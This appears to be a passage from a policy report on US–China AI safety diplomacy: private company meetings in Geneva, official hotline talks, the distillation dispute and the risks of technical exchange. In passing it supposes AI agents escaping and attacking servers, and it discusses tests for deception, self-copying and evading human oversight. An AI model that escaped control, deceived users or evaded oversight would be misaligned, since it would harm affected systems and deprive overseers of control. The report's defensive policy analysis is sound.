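A hotline also works only if somebody answers it. The Straits Times reported that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who had earlier called for companies to be more involved in unofficial dialogues, was more optimistic about the new proposal. He said the countries would only need to recognise that both were vulnerable, and would not have to trust each other first. Named contacts and agreed procedures could help them establish the facts early in a crisis.

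### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had said in a speech on 10 November that the meeting would advance the new AI dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

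It is hard to tell how much of this happened. The leaders met for an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also discussed trade and Iran. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards for AI would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

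Bessent described a firmer result in a television interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying that the presidents had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. This would cover much more than the Lima understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Without a text, outsiders cannot know what counts as a major operation or whether Xi would describe the conversation the same way.

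The dialogue seems to have stalled, at least in public. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The status of the dialogue and the notification system was unclear. The governments may have met at a lower level without announcing it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

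Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had warned after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so neither country has much reason to accept restraints. The Commerce Department illustrated the problem on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, when it further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

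### Did the company meetings help to bring about the official talks?

After the company meetings, the American and Chinese governments held official talks in the same city on some of the same risks. The organisers of the company meetings had reportedly briefed both governments, which might have encouraged American officials to propose the official talks.

Nobody in a position to know has said that the Geneva meetings led to the 2024 talks between the US and Chinese governments. White House staff traced the talks to the Woodside summit and did not mention any private meetings. Sullivan and Remler don't mention them in the Los Angeles Times either. These omissions are only weak evidence against a link, because officials seldom credit private meetings. But the talks are also easy to explain without Geneva. Governments had just discussed the same dangers at Bletchley, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue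 had been running since 2019, and the White House was looking for subjects to work on with Beijing.

The May 2024 government talks are also slight evidence against the company meetings having had a large influence. If Tsinghua's experts had persuaded officials after those meetings that loss of control was an urgent problem, the Chinese delegation would probably have shown more interest in it. The experts may have tried and failed, or the diplomats may have had orders to talk about chips regardless of what the scientists thought.

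The revival in 2026 has an even weaker connection to the company meetings, since it came more than two years later and officials attributed it to Mythos. It does, however, offer an example of good evidence of influence. In early September, Reuters reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, published in The Korea Times, that Craig Mundie had become an important go-between. Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. The story rests on an unnamed source, but it identifies a person, a task and the official talks he was helping to prepare. No comparable account exists for the 2023 meetings, so the claim that they helped bring about official talks remains a guess based on timing.

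### Shared commitments and closed doors

Companies from both countries came closest to a common position in Seoul, a week after the first official talks. On 21 May 2024, at the summit that followed Bletchley, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the three companies that had gone to Geneva (OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere) and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

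The British and South Korean governments organised the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, which signed them, has its origins at Tsinghua, but there is no evidence that the university connected its signature to the Geneva meetings. Despite this signature, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which bars American firms from supplying the company with controlled technology without a licence.

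In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a domestic industry association. By then, many leading developers in both countries had promised to test their models for serious risks, although they had mostly made these promises separately and under different sponsors.

Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting Chinese customers out. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but developers there could often reach its models through the company's programming interface. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would block this traffic, and it began doing so in July. Anthropic, which already excluded customers in China, went further in September 2025 and excluded any company more than half owned by firms in China or another country where it did not offer its services, wherever that company operated. Anthropic argued that such owners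 could be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that its models could help them compete with American developers.

These rules cover sales, so an Anthropic researcher can still attend a seminar with a Tsinghua professor. But in 2023 the laboratories could present themselves as scientists with a common problem. By 2025 Anthropic had said publicly that selling to Chinese-owned companies was a security risk, which made it awkward to treat those companies as partners in safety research.

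Wired reported that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major Western laboratory to send staff to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The conference is China's largest AI event, and safety had a prominent place on the programme. Premier Li Qiang used it to propose a global organisation for cooperation on AI, days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. China launched the organisation a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg.

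American and Chinese technology companies continued to do ordinary business that did not require them to talk about safety. Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited at an internet conference in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in November 2026, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times. American companies have also adopted Chinese models that anyone can download. For example, Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service (Maxwell, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of*, 2026).

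### The distillation dispute

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Companies commonly and legitimately do this with their own models, but disputes arise when the stronger model belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid it.

American accusations grew more serious during 2026. In April the White House science office said in a memo that Chinese actors were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, a process that stripped out safety protections. It didn't accuse the Chinese government of approving this. In June Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's model Fable to help build its own model, K3. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese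 firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns". The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew what the firms were doing.

China called the September accusation "groundless". It also countered that banning distillation is itself an unfair trade practice and shows that the United States wants to dominate the technology. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China discusses this argument in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The coverage reports the two governments' allegations and denials but gives little technical evidence, so it doesn't establish how much any Chinese model derives from an American one.

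The dispute makes technical cooperation harder even if some of the accusations are wrong. American officials had accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic. If an Anthropic engineer showed a Moonshot engineer how to test whether a model deceives its users, those officials would want to know what else the two discussed. The dispute also involves a safety risk that both companies could, in principle, discuss. If distillation copies a model's abilities without its protections, a dangerous ability that Anthropic has blocked could reappear in a model anyone can download. According to the Korea Times, American officials intended to raise distillation in the September talks.

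### Anthropic on pacing and on China

Anthropic's position on China became more prominent in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for AI companies to slow down in developing the most advanced models so that safety work could keep up, and for countries to eventually cooperate. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world".

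He connected the two positions through the size of the American lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead as large as possible. If American companies were nine months ahead, for example, they could spend up to nine months on extra testing without losing first place. Chip controls that widened the lead to a year would give them three more months.

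The available estimates of the gap are small. Geopolitechs reports that Amodei thought Chinese systems might be six to twelve months behind Mythos. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a September Mozilla report that put the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, just over four months behind closed American ones. On Amodei's reasoning, a gap that small leaves room for only a short delay unless China slows down too.

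Qian objects that nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington who wanted tighter controls, none had a clear answer, and she concluded that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If so, the moment to slow down may never arrive. Another problem is that Chinese officials already suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold their country back. Export controls may buy time for safety, but a company that asks for both export controls and safety measures in one essay confirms that suspicion, even if it is sincere about safety.

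The Chinese response was mostly hostile. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the American debate "fear-mongering". China Daily described Amodei's proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit". At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", though he accepted limits on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Schaefer thinks the Chinese leadership takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that Chinese progress is the risk.

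Anthropic has nevertheless argued for agreements that would include China. On 23 September Amodei told the UN Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They could then build ways to verify each other's promises, and later set up a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who spoke at the same session, also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

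OpenAI's position is similar. Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* that an executive there was cautiously optimistic about working with China and called communication a "starting place". The company also reportedly supports a bill in Congress to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. Two of the three companies that went to Geneva thus now ask for both cooperation on safety and tougher limits on technology.

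### The idea that laboratories should police themselves

Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that shortly before the September talks the American government had floated a proposal to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI. For example, if OpenAI noticed that some of its agents had escaped and were attacking servers in Shenzhen, its security team could warn the affected Chinese company within minutes, whereas a message passed through the two governments might take days.

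Competing companies in some industries already share warnings about hackers, so the idea is not far-fetched. But a useful warning often reveals something sensitive, such as how an agent escaped or which weakness it exploited. The American company would be giving that information to a firm that the US government might have accused of theft. Chinese companies would also worry that any report of an accident could be used to argue for tighter controls on them. Neither side could easily check whether the other was reporting everything.

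Neither government mentioned the proposal in its announcements after the September summit. The Straits Times said the official arrangement lacked a key element, private-sector involvement. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told the newspaper that the alert system was an easily achievable confidence-building measure but would change little about the competition, because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

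The omission could make the government channel much less useful, since officials can only pass on what they know. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How will the two superpowers tame artificial intelligence"), a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. It also notes that a voluntary White House accord signed in September sets no deadline for reporting. Chinese regulators have more power over companies, but several agencies share the job and some lack technical staff. Many of the best Chinese specialists work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Triolo told VOA that each government would need a domestic reporting system before the two could agree on when to alert each other.

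Singer had proposed in May 2026 another way to involve companies. He wanted American officials to work closely with frontier developers when preparing for talks, partly to avoid giving away trade secrets by accident. The two countries could compare how they red-team their models without revealing the prompts or any sensitive biology. Singer also saw signs that this might work better than in 2024. Shanghai AI Laboratory had run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark said the results resembled Anthropic's.

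### Have there been meetings like those of 2023?

The closest recent parallel was an October 2026 visit by a delegation from Beijing-based Concordia AI to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Maxwell, citing Politico, writes that the visitors briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety and discussed whether countries could coordinate a slowdown. According to Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and also asked how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

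During the Concordia AI visit, as in Geneva, staff of a Western laboratory met Chinese experts who did not work for a major Chinese developer. Unlike the Geneva meetings, the visit involved one laboratory and no mediator, and the visitors spoke about it under their own names. Concordia AI can explain what Chinese companies think, but it has less direct access to the leadership than the senior Tsinghua scholars do. Google DeepMind, which had only received a briefing about the Geneva meetings, has also joined discussions hosted by Concordia AI. Anthropic did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

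Anthropic staff also met Chinese experts privately at the 2026 Singapore meeting. The Geopolitechs commentary, drawing on its author's experience of Track II talks, says that exchanges among think tanks, experts and companies stayed fairly active while the official dialogue was frozen. It doesn't name the companies.

None of this coverage describes another meeting like those in Geneva, where a private convener brought together several Western laboratories and a group from Chinese state-backed institutions. It also does not describe private safety talks between an American laboratory and its direct Chinese competitors, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The reports are mostly from 2026 and contain little about 2024 and 2025, when talks could have taken place and stayed secret.

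## Should AI companies hold such meetings?

AI developers usually know more about their own models than anyone in government does, which is the simplest reason for sending their staff to meetings like those in Geneva. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described tests of AI systems in both countries as new and mostly unstandardised. Developers also update models after release, and users discover new abilities in them.

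Official talks often leave out AI developers. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said on a Brookings podcast that "intergovernmental" generally means companies aren't invited. Yet AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came mainly from private companies with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. Edelman also said that officials have little time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies.

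However, developers' knowledge is a reason for governments to consult companies, and governments can do that without private meetings abroad. An article in ChinaTalk proposes that the American government ask for public comments before official AI talks, as it did for a planned US–China trade board. Laboratories could then contribute publicly while officials still made the decisions. The Geneva meetings drew on only some developers' knowledge, since the large Chinese developers were absent.

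### Deniable talks between rivals

Edelman defends Track II mainly because it lets people explore where two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He compared it to a United Nations group of experts on cybersecurity that he was involved in for years. Its members tried to work out common understandings, which governments could then adopt in part or reject. Similarly, a Tsinghua professor and an Anthropic researcher could sketch a rule for reporting stolen models, and either government could drop it without embarrassment.

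But governments can ignore ideas from such meetings as easily as they can disown them. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) warns that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or even blame supposedly independent expertise. The deniability worked in Geneva, because no government had to defend anything when the story broke, but nobody has identified an idea from the meetings that a government later adopted.

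Unofficial contact can also continue when relations are bad. Edelman said the dialogue with Tsinghua, then seven years old, rested on mutual interest, not trust. Official contact has been less reliable. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official AI talks.

Talks may survive because they avoid whatever the governments are arguing about, in which case they may achieve little. The second Geneva meeting took place in the same month the United States tightened its chip controls, so contact was possible during a serious dispute. But there is no record of a third meeting, so the Geneva meetings are poor evidence that such contact lasts.

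### Do standards need the leading developers?

One Geneva participant thought international standards would be impossible without the agreement of "this set of actors". That claim is most convincing for safety rules that cost developers money. A small private meeting could help the leading companies agree on a definition or a test before taking it to a larger body.

The best reply is that larger bodies can draft standards, with more members and published procedures. Tencent and Baidu worked on security standards with Microsoft, Google and Meta in the coalition that GZERO Media described. A few leading companies might also favour requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. The Geneva participants couldn't have made absent developers use a standard they drafted.

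### What could leak

Critics of technical exchanges with China worry that safety research can also make AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers can use this method to make a model support either freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology.

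The 2024 IAPS brief, by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, distinguishes two kinds of leak. One is "proliferation", the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with military or other dangerous uses. The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", which reveals how good a country's or company's systems already are and can happen without any technical detail. If an OpenAI employee mentioned that the company had started testing a model for a dangerous ability, listeners might conclude that the model could plausibly have it. A sudden increase in safety precautions could suggest the same thing.

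Guest and Williams suggest reducing both risks by choosing topics carefully. The table gives examples from each of their themes.

| Theme | Lower-risk topic | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | Audit details that reveal a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased models |
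| International rules | New institutions; "red lines" for developers | Evidence from unreleased models |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI | When researchers should delay publishing | How a company protects its models from theft |
| Understanding the risks | How accidents could happen; published research | Problems found in a company's private models |
| Technical safety | Detecting unusual behaviour; keeping systems from seeking power | Better ways to use human feedback in training |
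| Safety tests | Tests for abilities that help a system evade human oversight | Tests for offensive abilities, such as building bioweapons |

Tests for offensive abilities are riskier to share because testers often have to use special prompts or extra training to bring out the ability first. Instructions for the test could help someone who wants to use the ability. Research on keeping systems from seeking power is safer to share, since a system that doesn't seek power may be less capable at some tasks. Even the safer topics carry some risk. Guest and Williams note that methods for testing whether an AI system can copy itself might also help people build better autonomous agents.

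In the 2023 IAPS paper, Guest, Michael Aird and Fynn Heide reply that people shouldn't overstate the danger of leaks. Researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who think sharing it would be harmful will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. Participants may be especially careful at a meeting between Americans and Chinese, where everyone is aware of industrial espionage.

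This reply works better for research that companies are willing to publish than for commercial secrets, which someone might accidentally reveal over dinner. It also doesn't cover spying, because Guest and Williams deliberately left out the risk that attending a dialogue makes people easier targets for spies.

None of the reports on the Geneva meetings describes a leak. Most of the reported topics, such as misinformation and investment in safety research, were fairly safe to discuss. The plan for further talks on aligning AI with each society's norms and values was riskier, because reinforcement learning from human feedback is one way to do that.

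### Commercial interests and secrecy

Companies also have money at stake. Anthropic supports tighter export controls in the name of American leadership in AI safety, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, but these controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's staff may sincerely believe that the controls make the world safer, but they weren't elected to represent the public, and their employer would benefit whether or not they are right.

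Academics and former officials have interests too, and companies already lobby governments at home. An unofficial meeting can't make law, so elected politicians can still reject what the companies propose. The objection therefore matters most when participants discuss public policy, as they reportedly did in Geneva, and least when they compare test methods. Having three competing companies present may have stopped any one of them from promoting its own products, but they still shared some interests.

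Who funds such meetings also matters. The Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans regarded as biased towards communism. Guest, Aird and Heide use this example to recommend non-partisan funding. The funder of the Geneva meetings remains unknown, so it is unclear whether they met that standard.

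Secrecy makes all these concerns harder to check. By contrast, the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists designed safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research, invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought their presence kept the conference from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists" that imposed its conclusions on everyone else. The US National Institutes of Health later adopted the conference's recommendations.

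Still, participants may speak more freely in private, and publicity can hurt them. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided the Pugwash conferences because it feared accusations of dealing with communist stooges. The IAPS paper describes a compromise in which organisers name only some participants and publish a short account of the meeting without revealing who said what.

The Geneva meetings are a good argument for this compromise. With no published account to check, some newspapers made the meetings look more official or more suspicious than the evidence supported. A few published paragraphs naming the companies and explaining that nobody spoke for a government would have prevented much of this without identifying any individual.

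### What can Chinese academics promise?

A Tsinghua professor can't commit Baidu to a safety test or China to a treaty. Trading firm commitments for good intentions would have been a bad deal for Western companies, but most of the people they sent probably couldn't make firm commitments either.

Chinese experts can also influence their leaders over time, as the Carnegie Endowment's account of the China AI Safety and Development Association suggests. Guest, Aird and Heide expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than Americans do, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. These ties help them pass ideas on to their government but may limit what they can say.

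The line between research institutes and developers is also less clear in China. The IAPS paper gives the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which receives money from the national and city governments and was a leading developer of advanced models in 2023. If staff from such an institute attended the Geneva meetings, the Chinese side had more practical experience than the word "academics" suggests.

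The organisers could have reduced the problem by explaining how much influence each participant had, since company staff could have mistaken a scholar's personal opinion for Chinese policy. Guest and his co-authors recommend such explanations because people may otherwise feel betrayed when a participant's employer ignores what the participant said.

### Can talking replace action?

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, believes China treats American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI. He told Politico, in remarks reported by Domino Theory, that he wants talks on AI safety only alongside tighter export controls. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts that dialogue can help manage risks, but warns that it can drift into binding agreements that only one side honours.

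Both warnings concern official talks and apply less to meetings like those in Geneva. Company staff can't lift export controls or sign treaties, and the Geneva talks evidently didn't stop the American government from tightening its chip controls. With company meetings, the greater danger is that companies could cite a dialogue as proof that they are responsible while changing nothing about how they build AI. There is no evidence that the three companies did this, as they kept the meetings private.

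Talking can also lead to action. Guest, Aird and Heide note that historians credit the Pugwash conferences with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. However, the three did not search for examples systematically, and people are more likely to remember successful conferences than ones that achieved nothing.

Guest and his co-authors also describe how dialogue could make things worse. To convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe, a speaker has to convince them that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners then want their own side to build it first. Guest and his co-authors say that they, and people they know in policy and AI research, have repeatedly seen this reaction. They suggest that facilitators keep discussions on safety and say little about military uses, because talking about those encourages people to think about winning.

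### Checking Geneva against the advice

The 2023 IAPS paper gives organisers 14 recommendations and describes three harms to avoid. It draws on past conferences, handbooks for Track II organisers and its authors' own knowledge of AI governance. The paper acknowledges that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues and that the handbooks mostly concerned violent conflicts. It came out after the second Geneva meeting, so the organisers couldn't have followed it, but it is still a useful checklist.

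| Recommendation | Geneva | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the dialogue and its funding non-partisan | Unknown | Nobody has reported who paid |
| Encourage a joint search for the truth instead of negotiation | Unknown | The stated aim was scientific, but nobody has described the discussions |
| Build trust between participants | Unknown | No report describes how they got on |
| Build trust between participants and facilitators | Unknown | No participant has publicly discussed the Shaikh Group's role |
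| Keep private who said what | Met | No report links a remark from the meetings to a named participant |
| Consider keeping attendees' names private | Met | No names have become public |
| Consider publishing a readout | Unknown | None has come to light, but the organisers may have considered one |
| Offer technical findings and help people understand each other | Unknown | No agenda or papers are public |
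| Sometimes use working groups | Unknown | No report describes the format |
| Choose people who will engage constructively | Unknown | The participants remain unnamed |
| Consider including several countries | Met | Cohere is Canadian, though no report mentions anyone from a neutral country |
| Balance new and returning participants | Unknown | Different people may have come in July and October |
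| Choose a suitable location | Met | The paper gives Switzerland as an example of neutral ground |
| Reduce language barriers | Unknown | No report mentions interpreters or a glossary |
| Avoid promoting stronger AI at the expense of safety | Met | The reported topics were risks, safety research and related policy |
| Avoid damaging participants' influence | Unknown | The organisers reportedly briefed governments, but the effect on participants is unclear |
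| Avoid spreading technical know-how | Unknown | No ground rules are public |

The Geneva meetings satisfied five of the 17 points, and the record shows no clear failure on the other 12. This is a weak endorsement, because the organisers could satisfy most of the five by choosing a Swiss city, inviting a Canadian company and keeping names private. The gaps in the record include funding and protection against leaks, which critics would most want to know about. A company that receives a similar invitation could ask about both before it accepts.

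### Topics on which the two countries already agree

Companies also need to know which subjects are likely to produce a useful conversation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The researchers, from Oxford University, the Safe AI Forum and other institutions, collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed, then rated how closely the two countries agreed on each.

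| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Safety tests, including simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
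| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; legal liability; trial schemes |

The two countries agreed most on fairly ordinary problems. On dangerous abilities, they often used similar words for different concerns. A Chinese state-linked research academy tested whether models produced information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In his 2023 executive order, Biden was more concerned with whether AI would help people build chemical or biological weapons beyond what the internet already allowed. Two experts could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and then design quite different tests.

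The results have important limits. The American documents included Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded, and company reports from only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers discussed difficult classifications but didn't formally measure how consistently they classified passages. They acknowledged that agreement on a topic doesn't make it the most valuable one to discuss. The January 2025 edition, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, explains that they set aside topics that were too sensitive or linked to existing tensions.

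The recommendation on content provenance matters most to companies. Siddiqui and colleagues say the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which brings together leading American companies, could involve Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them. Separate talks would be easier to start because the existing members wouldn't have to change how they work. But if the two groups then adopted different labels, a phone in Toronto might not recognise the label on a video marked as artificial in Shenzhen.

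The researchers also recommend talks on technical standards for reliability and testing, limited to the safety of commercial products. American companies may have a legal reason to prefer recognised standards work to private meetings, because the Biden administration created exemptions that let them deal with Chinese entities to develop standards. It is unclear whether a meeting like those in Geneva would qualify for them.

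Either type of meeting could include the Chinese developers who were absent in 2023. The distillation dispute has since made it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to meet with them, but engineers can agree on how to label a fake video without explaining how they trained the model that made it.
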